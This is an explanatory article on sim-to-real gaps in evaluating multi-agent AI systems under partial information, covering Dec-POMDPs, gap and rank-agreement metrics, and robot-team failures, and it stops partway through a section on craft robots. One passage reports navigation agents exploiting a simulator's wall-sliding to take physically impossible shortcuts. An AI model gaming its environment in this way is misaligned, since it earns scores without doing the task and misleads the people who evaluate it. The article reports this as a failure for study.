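# Sim-to-real gaps and the evaluation of multi-agent AI systems under limited information

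## What is a sim-to-real gap when several agents act on partial information?

A sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's score in simulation and its score on the same measure in deployment, where it works with real machines, people or services and its actions have real effects. Developers test most multi-agent AI systems in simulation because a crash there does no real damage and they can run a test thousands of times. How useful such a test is depends on how well its result carries over to deployment.

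The term "sim-to-real gap" comes from robotics, where it is also called the "reality gap". *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on real robots is slow and costly, so engineers train control programs in simulation, where the programs can earn high scores by exploiting the simulation's errors. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agents that run on large language models, whose developers also train and test them on clean, curated tasks.

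### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, share a narrow hospital corridor with a blind corner. Each is an agent, meaning a program that receives observations and chooses actions. The state is everything about the situation that matters at a given moment, such as where both robots are, how fast they are moving and whether the door at the end is shut. Robot A has no direct access to the state. Its observation is whatever its own laser scanner and wheel sensors return, so it doesn't include a robot behind the corner. Its actions might be to advance, wait, reverse or sound a tone. The transition is the rule, usually partly random, that produces the next state from the current state and both robots' actions. The reward is a number that scores each step, with points added for delivering a parcel and subtracted for a collision.

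A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, and a joint policy is the set of all the agents' policies. The corridor has partial observability because neither robot's observations reveal the whole state. It also has information asymmetry because the robots hold different information. Two robots that shared one blurred ceiling camera would have partial observability without information asymmetry.

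The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) writes it as a tuple of seven parts, ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩:

- I is the set of agents.
- S is the set of possible states.
- A holds the actions open to each agent. One action from every agent makes a joint action.
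- T gives the probability that a joint action, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R gives the reward for a joint action in a state. The whole team receives this one number.
- Ω holds the observations that each agent can receive.
- O gives the probability of each combination of observations, one per agent, once a joint action has led to s′.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, add a start state and a fixed number of steps, and look for the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. Because control is decentralised, robot A's policy maps only the history of A's own observations to an action. A cannot use what only B has observed unless B communicates it, and communication is itself an action that takes time. With a single agent, the model reduces to a POMDP, the standard model of decision-making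 with incomplete information.

A partially observable stochastic game differs from a Dec-POMDP only in that each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ, so interests may conflict. If the two robots belong to rival courier firms, each gains when the other gives way. There is then no single total reward to maximise, and how good a policy is depends on what the other agents do. The Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all the reward functions are the same. Bernstein and colleagues note that essentially the same model is also called a "partially observable identical payoff stochastic game".

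### The gap as a number

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ is any measure of performance, say the share of parcels that arrive on time, ψ_s is its value in simulation and ψ_r its value in reality. They attach a condition: ψ must be calibrated and applied identically on both sides. If the simulator counts every touch as a collision while the hospital logs only the collisions that a nurse reports, the subtraction mixes a difference in behaviour with a difference in record-keeping. For a team, π is the joint policy.

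Aljalbout and colleagues separate this difference in scores from the mismatch between the two environments. The distinction matters in practice because nobody can build an exact replica, but a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors can transfer well without one. A small error at the blind corner could make a policy fail even if a much larger error in the colour of the walls would not affect it.

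Scores can be wrong in their level or in their order. *DREAM* (2026) reports an error in level alone. It compares three robot-control policies on two tasks, one with blocks and a bowl and one with fruit to pack, both on the physical robot and in a simulated reconstruction of the scene. The gap was mostly negative, with simulated success 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. The exception was one policy on one task, where the two rates were the same and near the bottom of the range. On both tasks, the three policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the robot. However, three policies have only six possible orders, so a random guess would be right a sixth of the time.

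If policy π₁ outperforms π₂ in reality by a margin D = ψ_r(π₁) − ψ_r(π₂), its margin in simulation is D + G(π₁) − G(π₂). When both policies have the same gap, the gaps cancel and the simulated margin equals D, even if both scores are far from their real values. The simulation reverses the order of the two policies only if G(π₂) exceeds G(π₁) by more than D.

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), a test of simulated scenes for comparing robot policies, applies this distinction by counting a ranking failure only when the policies' order changes or becomes a tie. If both success rates fall but the order holds, it counts only a change of rate. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) treats preserving rankings and failure patterns as more important than matching absolute success rates. That priority is right for a developer choosing between two policies, but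 it doesn't help a hospital decide whether either robot is safe enough to admit, since the better policy may still collide too often. Rank agreement, the extent to which a simulation puts competing systems in the same order as deployment does, therefore answers a narrower question than absolute success rates do, and researchers measure it with separate correlation statistics.

### Four places where a simulator can be wrong

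Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the decision process: observation, action, transition and reward. In *Sim2Signal*, Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used the same division in an experiment on traffic lights. They trained signal controllers in one simulator and moved them to a second that stood in for the real world. They calibrated the two simulators to give nearly the same travel times, then altered one part at a time. Each alteration made the controllers perform worse. Using a simulator in place of the real world let them isolate the effect of each mismatch, but the experiment doesn't show how large each mismatch is on an actual street.

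**Observation.** A simulated laser scanner traces clean rays to clean surfaces. The strength of a real echo depends on the surface's material and the beam's angle. Aljalbout and colleagues list these effects among those that simulators reproduce poorly. A polished door may therefore look quite different to robot A in reality than in simulation.

A language-model agent observes text, so the mismatch can be in the language used. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to another program that name a function and fill in its parameters. Standard tests mostly give the user's request in English. Liu and colleagues report figures from an earlier multilingual study in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones. For the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. In the typical failure, the model understands the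 request and picks the right tool, then fills a parameter with a Chinese word where the program accepts only an English one. All five models in the comparison made more errors in Chinese and Hindi than in Igbo, which is surely much the rarest of the three in their training data. If poor comprehension were the cause, Igbo should have produced the most errors, so the pattern fits a fault in execution. The study varied only the language of the instruction, so it measures one part of the gap. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* that the usual metrics for tool calling miss this failure entirely.

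**Action.** Most simulated motors deliver the commanded force at once, but real motors lag and their gears have play. In the traffic experiment, Rafi and colleagues made signals change 20 to 60 seconds after the controller's command, and this delay caused the highest median loss of any family of settings. With several robots, delays also put their actions out of sync. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) points out that simulated robots finish each step together while real ones take different times, so the same commands from the same starting state can lead to different next states.

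A language-model agent's possible actions are the tools it can call. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered 199 tool-calling tasks in 22 ways, each matching a problem described in a bug report from real agent software or in a published study. In one bug report, OpenAI's software kit for building agents froze because two servers offered tools with the same name. When the researchers added decoy tools, some with the right tool's name but the wrong parameters, most of the 21 models tested lost between 10 and 20 percentage points of accuracy.

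The **transition**, meaning what happens after an agent acts, can differ between simulation and reality. A robot's battery voltage sags under load, which reduces the force its motors can deliver, but few simulators model batteries. When a language-model agent calls a tool, test environments usually return a correct answer immediately, while real services can time out, refuse access or send back garbled data. Zhou and colleagues replaced the reply to the first call with such an error, and accuracy fell by roughly 30 points on average. They also sorted the failures of one three-billion-parameter model by type. In 380 of 808 failures, the model wrote the user a message, often advising them to try again later, when it should have made a second call.

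**Reward.** In simulation, the penalty for a collision can be based on exact contact data, which a real robot does not have. Language-model agents are mostly trained and tested for correct answers, whereas the firm that deploys them also wants to limit delay and the fees for each use of a commercial service. The formula for G is hard to apply to this mismatch. In the traffic experiment, the "real" objective included carbon dioxide and near-collisions, which the training simulator could not compute, so there was no simulated score to subtract from. Rafi and colleagues instead used regret, which is the reward of a controller trained directly on the true objective minus the reward of the transferred one.

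Researchers classify problems under the four headings differently. Zhou and colleagues report their largest drop, about 40 points, under "reward", but they altered the names and descriptions of tools, including advertised prices and response times. That tests whether misleading labels sway a model's choice, which is quite different from changing the objective. They also found that disturbed observations lowered performance by less than 5 points, while Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, found disturbed "tool output or observation" to be the main bottleneck. Part of this conflict probably comes from how the tests are classified. Zhou and colleagues' observation tests consist of typing errors and paraphrases in requests and tool descriptions, and they put faulty tool replies under "transition", although their own definition of an observation includes tool outputs. The models Zhou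 and colleagues tested are also small or, like OpenAI's o4-mini, superseded, so the sizes of the drops may not hold for current systems.

### The other agents

A single robot in an empty corridor could fail for any of these reasons. When there are two robots, one could also fail because the other behaves differently in the hospital than in the simulator.

Write q(b | s) for the probability that robot B takes action b in state s, counting B's past observations as part of the state. From robot A's side, the probability that action a leads to state s′ is

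P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

T is the physics of the corridor and q is B's behavior. A simulator with perfect physics still gives A the wrong P if its q is wrong. Better measurements of friction or motor lag would not fix this error, even though it could be classed as a transition error. q can also change as soon as B's manufacturer updates the software.

The ranking of two policies can depend on q, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the simulated B gives way 95 times in 100, and the real B, from another manufacturer, only 60 times. A policy of always advancing succeeds whenever B gives way, so it scores 95% in simulation and 60% in deployment. A cautious policy that waits for an empty corridor delivers on time in 80% of runs with either companion. Even if the simulation models every wall, wheel and sensor exactly, it ranks always advancing above waiting,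 although waiting would work better in the hospital.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) makes the same point about programs that defend computer networks. Simulated attackers determine which threats the defending agent meets in training, and simulated ordinary users supply the harmless traffic. If the simulation omits these users, the defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that disrupt everyone's work.

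A simulated partner that behaves differently from the real one does more harm when information is limited. If A could see the whole corridor, it could notice that B was not slowing down, and stop. Behind a blind corner, A must use B's habits to infer where B is and what it will do. Suppose B is approaching in half of all cases and, in simulation, sounds a tone 98% of the time when it approaches. If A hears nothing, the chance that B is coming is 0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5), or about 2%, so advancing is a good choice. The real B sounds its tone only half the time when it approaches, so after the same silence the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5), or one in three. A's microphone works perfectly in both settings, but what silence implies depends on B's policy, and A cannot tell from a single encounter that the policy has changed.

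B has the reverse problem, since the usefulness of a tone depends on whether A will heed it. This is why an agent needs beliefs about both the state and the other agents' policies or histories to act optimally, as *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Such beliefs can rarely be calculated exactly. With two possible observations, two actions and three steps, a robot's policy must fix an action for 14 different histories, which gives 16,384 policies per robot and about 268 million pairs. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve the general problem for two or more agents in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time.

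Developers therefore use approximations. They give each agent some form of memory and commonly train the whole team together in simulation, where the agents adapt to one another's habits. The resulting conventions are efficient but often arbitrary, as Tessera and colleagues note, and they fail easily with unfamiliar partners. A robot that learned from its training partner to read silence as an empty corridor will read silence the same way with every other robot, including those that don't share the convention.

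## How is a simulation's power to predict deployment measured?

Researchers run the same policies in simulation and in deployment and compare the two sets of scores. Each policy gives one value of the gap G. To find out whether the simulator also ranks competing policies correctly, researchers need scores for several policies and a statistic for how well the two sets agree.

### The paired comparison

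The design has four steps:

1. Choose several policies of differing quality and freeze them, so that the same program runs on both sides.
2. Match the starting conditions. If the mug stands left of the plate in a real trial, it stands there in the simulated one too, and the policy gets the same instruction.
3. Fix one success criterion and apply it on both sides.
4. Run each policy many times in each setting and compare the success rates.

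*DREAM* follows this design closely. Its three policies learned each task from the same 100 demonstrations, which a person recorded by controlling the robot arm remotely. The researchers ran 15 trials per policy and task, with matching object positions and identical success criteria on the robot and in the reconstruction.

Real trials require more work than simulated ones because they tie up a robot and someone has to reset the scene. Some researchers therefore use real scores from RoboArena, a shared benchmark whose contributors test policies at their own sites on a standard robot-arm set-up. This saves robot time, but the scenes and success criteria may not match those in the simulation.

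### Pearson, Spearman and MMRV

Write Rᵢ for the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ for its simulated success rate, R̄ and S̄ for the averages, and n for the number of policies. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when S is plotted against R. A value of 1 means that all the points lie on a rising line, 0 means there is no linear relation, and −1 means that they all lie on a falling line. As long as the line rises, its slope and height don't affect r, so a simulator that halves every success rate or adds 15 points to each still gets r = 1.

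The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. Without ties, it reduces to ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two ranks. Because ρ ignores the size of the gaps between scores, swapping two neighbouring policies lowers it by the same amount whether their scores are nearly equal or far apart.

Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, puts the margins back. It became known through SIMPLER, a 2024 suite of simulated robot tasks. For each pair of policies, let V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and reality order the two differently, and 0 if they agree. Then

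MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

For each policy, the formula takes the largest real-world performance gap between it and any policy the simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps over all policies. A lower score is better, and zero means that the simulation reverses no pair.

Here are four policies with invented scores:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real rank | Simulated rank |
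|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 |
| M | 0.55 | 0.75 | 3 | 2 |
| N | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.1544 / 0.1570, or about 0.98. L and M swap ranks between simulation and reality, so Σdᵢ² = 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Their real performance differs by 0.05, so the largest rank violation for each is 0.05. K and N have no violations, so MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 4 = 0.025.

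A developer who picks the simulated winner gets K, the right choice. One choosing between only L and M picks M and loses 5 points of real success. MMRV also limits how much real success a developer can lose by picking the simulated winner. If that policy is not the real winner, the two form a misordered pair, so the maximum for each is at least their margin. Barring ties, the loss is then at most n × MMRV / 2, which is 0.05 here.

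This simulator overstates success by 15 points on average. None of the three statistics measures this error, so researchers must also check the average gap.

### What paired tests have found

In an early study of indoor navigation, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy of it and ran nine navigation policies in both. They called the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores the "sim-vs-real correlation coefficient". For success rate, it was only 0.18. Agents in the simulator slid along walls when they hit them, whereas a real robot stops. The agents had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through space that a robot could not cross. After the researchers retuned the simulator's settings, the coefficient rose to 0.844.

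Several groups reported higher values in 2026, this time for robot arms that handle objects. Most of the policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced the physics simulator with a video model, a neural network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's action. They started it from the opening images of real RoboArena trials and ran eight policies through 4,186 simulated trials of 30 seconds each. GPT-4o, a language model, graded progress in each trial from 0 to 5. The scores' correlation with the RoboArena leaderboard was 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman). With pass/fail grading, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922. One likely reason is that the video model sometimes makes an object vanish, which pass/fail grading counts as a failure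 by the policy.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting images to show eight extreme settings, such as a mine tunnel and a spacecraft interior, and still found a correlation of 0.970. The real scores again came from the ordinary RoboArena trials. The simulated ranking evidently changes little across settings, but no real robots were tested in the extreme ones, so it is unknown whether the real ranking would change there.

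*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) used physics simulators and a library of more than 230,000 indoor scenes. For picking up an object, its simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with results from 752 real RoboArena trials. The simulated and real tests were only loosely matched. The simulated rooms were not copies of the real ones, and a simulated pick succeeded once the object rose by a centimetre, whereas the real scores included partial credit. Scores on different scales can still be correlated, but subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful G. For opening and closing drawers and doors, there were fewer real trials, and the correlations were positive but less certain.

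*DREAM*, with its closer match, had Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on its two tasks and an MMRV of zero on both, even though its simulation was pessimistic. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) built simulated scenes automatically from video. Over seven tasks and five types of policy, it had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018. PolaRiS, an earlier method of reconstructing scenes, had a Pearson correlation more than 0.59 lower.

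That comparison used policies without extra training in either simulator, and such training can change the correlation considerably. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports that a little training inside one simulator, REALM, raised its average Spearman correlation with reality from 0.700 to 0.875. The coefficient therefore depends on the test procedure as well as the simulator, and another laboratory may get a different value from the same software.

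The same study reports the results least favorable to simulators in this group. It ran five policies in three simulators and on a real arm, and varied the tasks in four ways: changed lighting or image quality, a new layout, a reworded instruction, or an unfamiliar object. Before the extra training, average Spearman correlations ranged from 0.400 for SIMPLER to 0.700 for REALM. The simulator VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly under reworded instructions (ρ = 1), but its ranking under visual changes was uncorrelated with the real one (ρ = 0).

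The researchers also checked whether policies failed for the same reasons in simulation and on the real robot arm. For each policy and disturbance, they subtracted the policy's success rate under that disturbance from its best rate across all disturbances, then divided by the difference between its best and worst rates. The least damaging disturbance scores 0 and the most damaging 1. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects averaged 1.00, new layouts 0.68, reworded instructions 0.24 and visual changes 0.01. The order was the same in REALM. In VLA-Arena, new layouts were the most damaging, at 1.00, and unfamiliar objects scored only 0.30. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on the wrong weakness, even where its ranking of policies was correct.

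### Why a few policies are weak evidence

Some of the variation between 0 and 1 in VLA-Arena's results may be due to chance, because each success rate comes from a limited number of trials and each correlation from a limited number of policies.

If a policy succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55% to 93% (by Wilson's method). *DREAM*'s gaps of 7 to 14 percentage points correspond to roughly one or two trials out of 15, so they give only a rough estimate of how much the simulator underestimates real success. Ranking policies with similar success rates is even harder. If L and M in the table truly succeed 60% and 55% of the time and each gets 15 real trials, the worse policy will come out ahead about a third of the time. Telling them apart would take around 1,500 real trials of each, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance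 of detecting the difference.

Such noise tends to lower correlations. Jeon and colleagues found that their correlations rose as they added trials. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* used only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and disturbance, or at most 45 per policy and disturbance across the nine tasks. The zero correlation for visual changes may therefore reflect noisy real scores as well as a poor simulator.

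More trials do not make up for having too few policies. Ronald Fisher's standard method for calculating a 95% interval for a Pearson correlation r converts r to z = artanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of policies, and converts back. For the four policies in the table, r = 0.98 has a 95% interval from 0.41 to above 0.999. Five policies with r = 0.911, the mean in *SimFoundry*, would give an interval from 0.15 to 0.99 on a single task, although agreement over seven tasks is stronger evidence. With three policies, as in *DREAM*, n − 3 is zero and the method gives no interval.

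Rank correlations have the same weakness. Four policies have 24 possible orders, and four of those give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8. A simulator that ranked the policies at random would have a one-in-six chance of doing at least as well as the one in the table.

Eight policies give a much narrower interval when the fit is very close. For the correlation of 0.989 in *RoboWorld*, Fisher's interval is 0.94 to 0.998. But the calculation assumes that the policies are independent draws from the population a developer cares about, and robot policies are often related. Three of those in the *MolmoSpaces* tests, for instance, are versions of one model, π₀. If related policies succeed and fail on the same tasks, a set of eight that includes them provides less information than eight unrelated policies would.

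The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ in quality. *DREAM* trained one of its three policies from scratch specifically to cover a wider range of performance. This is sensible, because policies of equal quality can't be ranked, but it also makes a high correlation easier to reach. In the table, the correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.91 without the weakest policy, N, and to −1 with only L and M left. A developer near the end of a project is usually choosing between candidates as close as L and M, and a correlation computed on a mixture of good and bad policies is little help with that choice.

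### Finding which part of the simulator is wrong

A large gap or a low correlation does not show what caused it. One way to find the cause is to replace the simulated components with real ones, one at a time, and see when the score drops. In their traffic experiment, Rafi and colleagues altered parts of one simulator to imitate mismatches between simulated and real components. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) used real hardware in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*.

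Their platform is a small model of the "autonomous Internet of Things", in which sensors, computers and switches run equipment without a human operator. To keep it cheap and safe, the equipment is a computer playing the video game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning in simulation and tested it for 100 games in each of three conditions:

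- **Simulation.** The agent receives images straight from the game program, and the game waits for each action.
- **Camera input.** A camera films the screen and supplies the images. The game still waits.
- **Full real system.** A camera films the screen of a second computer. The agent acts through an electronic keyboard that holds each key down for 116 milliseconds, and the game keeps running whether or not the agent has acted.

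A score of 0 means random play and 1 means the level of an average human player. The agent's typical score (the mean of the middle half of its games) was 11.61 in simulation, 0.006 with camera input and 0.021 in the full system. The camera alone reduced the agent from superhuman to nearly random play. The camera's images were slightly blurred, distorted and dim, but a person could have played from them.

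The keyboard and the running clock may also lower the score, but Zhou and colleagues added them when the score was already at the floor, so any further harm could not show. They did not test the fourth combination, which pairs clean images with a real keyboard and a game that does not wait. Training results give indirect evidence that the keyboard and clock matter. An agent trained with camera input reached 0.65, while one trained in the full system reached 0.49 after the same number of steps. However, each condition had only one trained agent, so the difference could come from the training run.

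The "camera" combines several components. When the researchers moved the cropped image up by five pixels, both of the agents trained on camera images fell to about 0.02. So a change in framing alone can ruin a policy that has learned to cope with blur and dimness. Dividing the system into more components would show more, but k components, each real or simulated, give 2ᵏ combinations, and each combination needs its own trials.

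Swapping parts can also show why two simulators disagree. The study of three simulators used somewhat different objects in each, which might have been why their rankings differed. To check, the researchers took one REALM task, putting a banana in a box, and replaced the banana with corn, a zucchini, a hotdog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn. Success rates changed, but the policies stayed in the same order. The researchers concluded that the simulator's realism matters more than the choice of object. The evidence is thin, because they tested only one task and all six objects are long and narrow, so a robot can probably grasp them all in much the same way.

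### When the score belongs to several agents

These correlations are for single agents. *SimFoundry* includes two-arm tasks, but one policy controls both arms, so they count as one agent.

When two robots decide separately, their success rate depends on both policies. Eight candidate policies make 36 possible pairs and 330 possible teams of four, if robots can share the same policy. At 15 real trials each, testing every pair takes 540 trials and testing every team takes 4,950. A researcher will have to test a sample of the combinations, which can easily miss the ones that fail.

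The 36 pairs come from only eight policies, and each policy appears in eight pairs, so one badly simulated policy distorts eight points at once. Putting n = 36 into Fisher's formula would therefore give far too narrow an interval. To estimate the uncertainty properly, researchers would need to resample whole policies, along with every pair that contains them.

Matching the starting conditions is harder too, especially under partial observability. In the corridor with the blind corner, two trials match only if robot B starts in the same place out of A's sight and with the same memory contents. *RoboWorld* starts its simulations from camera images, which would not be enough here because the video model would have to fill in whatever lay outside the picture, including robot B. This may do little harm when the scene is a single arm over a table.

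Even a simulator that predicted every pairing perfectly could lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that the hospital has two makes of robot that behave like the simulated and the real B in the earlier corridor example, so that one gives way 95% of the time and the other 60%. If w is the share of encounters with the more yielding make, waiting still succeeds 80% of the time, and always advancing succeeds at a rate of

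0.95w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 + 0.35w

This exceeds 0.80 only when w is above about 57%. Even if a simulator predicted all four success rates exactly, with a Pearson correlation of 1 and an MMRV of zero across the pairings, the better policy would still depend on w.

A developer often does not know w, and it can change if the hospital later buys a make of robot that did not exist during testing. A single average score therefore rests on an unstated assumption about who will be in the corridor. A cross-play table gives the score for each pairing, so the hospital can apply its own mix. Where the other parties are people or road traffic, researchers can also compare the simulated parties with records of real ones, using measures such as the User-Sim Index and calibration error for simulated users or realism scores for traffic. If the mix remains unknown, the developer can at least report the mix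 at which the better policy changes. Here, always advancing is better only if the hospital expects more than 57% of encounters to be with robots that usually give way.

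## Why do robot teams trained in simulation do worse on hardware?

A robot team can do worse on hardware than in simulation even when every robot keeps the partner it trained with. Sensors, position estimates, motors and radio links all differ from their simulated versions, and real robots take unequal amounts of time to finish their actions. These errors can also spread from one robot to another. If robot B misjudges its position and reports it to robot A, robot A plans around the wrong position.

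### Sensing, position and movement

Many simulators add sensor noise of a fixed size, generated independently for each reading. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real noise varies with motion, temperature, light and surface, and that an error in one reading tends to carry over into the next. Averaging several readings therefore cancels much of the simulated noise but far less of the real noise.

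Occlusion, where something blocks a sensor's view, can remove a reading. The robot cars in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* locate themselves by filming printed markers. To enter a folding ramp, which is open on only one side, they have to turn round and reverse in so that the camera still faces the markers. Missed detections can also make a run fail. In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2025), two humanoid robots played football around a stationary defender, and some runs failed because a robot did not detect the defender.

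Each robot also has to estimate its own position, usually from its wheels, motion sensors and laser scans. In the factory experiment reported in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026), two robots send each other these estimates, and each robot's policy uses both. If each estimate has a typical error of 10 cm along the corridor, the figure the researchers used in their noisy simulations, and the two errors are independent, the typical error in the distance between the robots is 10 × √2, or about 14 cm.

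Some experiments largely avoid this problem. In *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real*, Candela, Parada and colleagues (2022) tracked their miniature cars with external cameras accurate to half a millimetre. A hospital corridor would have no such cameras, so performance could drop more there.

Motors also introduce error. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, measured how far two wheeled robots moved when a policy commanded a 20 cm step. Under three standard methods for transferring policies to hardware, the robots moved only 13 to 15 cm. Over ten such steps, a robot would cover about 1.4 m instead of 2 m. If both robots fell short equally, they would arrive late but stay in formation. But Candela and colleagues found that even robots of the same design behave differently because of small differences in their parts.

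*IDEA* addresses this problem with a controller on each robot that measures the movement and corrects it until the step is complete. The policy chooses only the step, such as "ahead" or "left", and the controller runs the motors. With this controller, a step meant to be 20 cm measured 19.4 cm.

### Lost and late messages

Messages between simulated robots usually arrive instantly, but on real robots they can arrive late or not at all. A robot driving at 0.5 m/s, the speed limit in the factory experiment, moves 10 cm during a 0.2-second delay, so the position its partner receives is off by 10 cm. If the robot reports its position five times a second and three reports in a row are lost, the error can reach 40 cm before the next report arrives.

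Aljalbout and colleagues add that many robots slow to a safe stop when they lose their connection for too long, a behaviour that simulators almost never include. In a team, a robot that loses its connection can therefore stop in another robot's path.

Delays also occur inside a single robot. In *EAGERx* (2024), a policy trained in an ordinary simulator did much worse on the physical device, where sensor readings and motor commands travelled on separate schedules and the policy sometimes acted on old readings.

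Candela and colleagues describe an earlier remedy for teams, in which robots read from a shared board of information that may be incomplete or out of date. A policy trained this way at least learns not to rely on fresh messages. The team experiments described here did not vary message loss on its own, so they do not show how much of the performance drop on hardware it causes.

### Asynchrony

Real robots, unlike simulated ones, do not all finish each step at the same time. A craft robot takes about a second to move forward one block from a standstill, but less if it is already rolling. A sequence with turns takes longer than a straight run of the same number of actions. If a robot is still busy when the next command arrives, it finishes its current action first.

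In an example with invented times, robots A and B share a row of six squares. A starts on square 1, and B starts on square 4, facing the wall. B has to turn and then drive to square 6 while A follows. A strip curtain between squares 3 and 4 hides B from A. B sounds a tone as it starts to turn, and A learned in training that square 4 is free two steps after the tone. In the simulator, every action takes one second. On hardware, driving one square takes one second, but turning takes three.

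| Time | Simulator: A | Simulator: B | Hardware: A | Hardware: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Square 1 | Square 4, facing the wall | Square 1 | Square 4, facing the wall |
| After step 1 | Square 2 | Square 4, turned | Square 2 | Square 4, a third of the way round |
| After step 2 | Square 3 | Square 5 | Square 3 | Square 4, two thirds of the way round |
| After step 3 | Square 4 | Square 6 | Has driven into B | Square 4 |

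Both teams start in the same state and choose the same first joint action, "A advances, B turns", but their next states differ. The simulator has no state in which B is a third of the way through its turn, so neither policy was trained on one. A's sensors and motors work perfectly, and B carries out every command correctly. The collision happens because the tone marks when B began to turn, and A has learned to infer from it when B will leave.

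*Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Real-Time Multi-Robot Cooperative Exploration* (2023) notes that the standard Dec-POMDP cannot capture this behaviour, because it assumes that all agents act at the same steps. A modeller could still use a Dec-POMDP by dividing time into very short steps and including the unfinished part of each action in the state. But this would add many more states to the model and many more steps to every task, which would make learning harder.

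*IDEA* keeps the simulator's long steps and makes the hardware follow them. Before each action, every robot reports to one designated robot that it is ready. When all have reported, the designated robot signals them to start together. In the example, A would wait on square 2 until B had finished turning, so the two would not collide, but the three steps would take five seconds instead of three.

Larger teams lose more time to waiting, because each step lasts as long as its slowest action. If each robot's action independently takes one second nine times out of ten and three seconds otherwise, a step lasts 1.4 seconds on average with two robots and 2.3 seconds with ten. A lost ready signal would also hold up the whole team until the sender repeated it.

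The mathematical argument for *IDEA* depends on this synchronisation. Let V be the expected total reward when each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and let ε be the largest average distance between the simulated and real next states after the same joint action from the same state. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γLε / (1 − γ)

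For γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 times Lε, so a small mismatch per step can add up to a large loss. L is also large where a few centimetres separate a clean pass from a crash, as at a narrow gate. The robots must start their actions together for ε to stay small. In the example, B is one square away from its simulated position after two steps.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested two robots on four navigation tasks, with 10 real runs per method and task. If every run without a collision or timeout counts as a success, *IDEA* succeeded in 36 of 40 runs, with no collisions, and the three standard methods together succeeded in 55 of 120. But the researchers introduced the step controller and the synchronisation together and did not test either alone. Of the 65 failures under the standard methods, 43 were timeouts. Robots that cover only two thirds of each step could easily run out of time even if perfectly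 synchronised, so much of the improvement may come from the controller.

### The craft-robot experiment

*Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* lets the robots run asynchronously and changes how they are trained. Its robot cars work in an arena with hollow blocks and folding ramps. A car can drive under a block, lift it and carry it, or unfold a ramp to reach a second floor. In the cooperative task, the cars arrange blocks to form the letters "TPX". In the competitive task, two teams each try to build a two-floor structure, but the arena has one block too few for both to finish.

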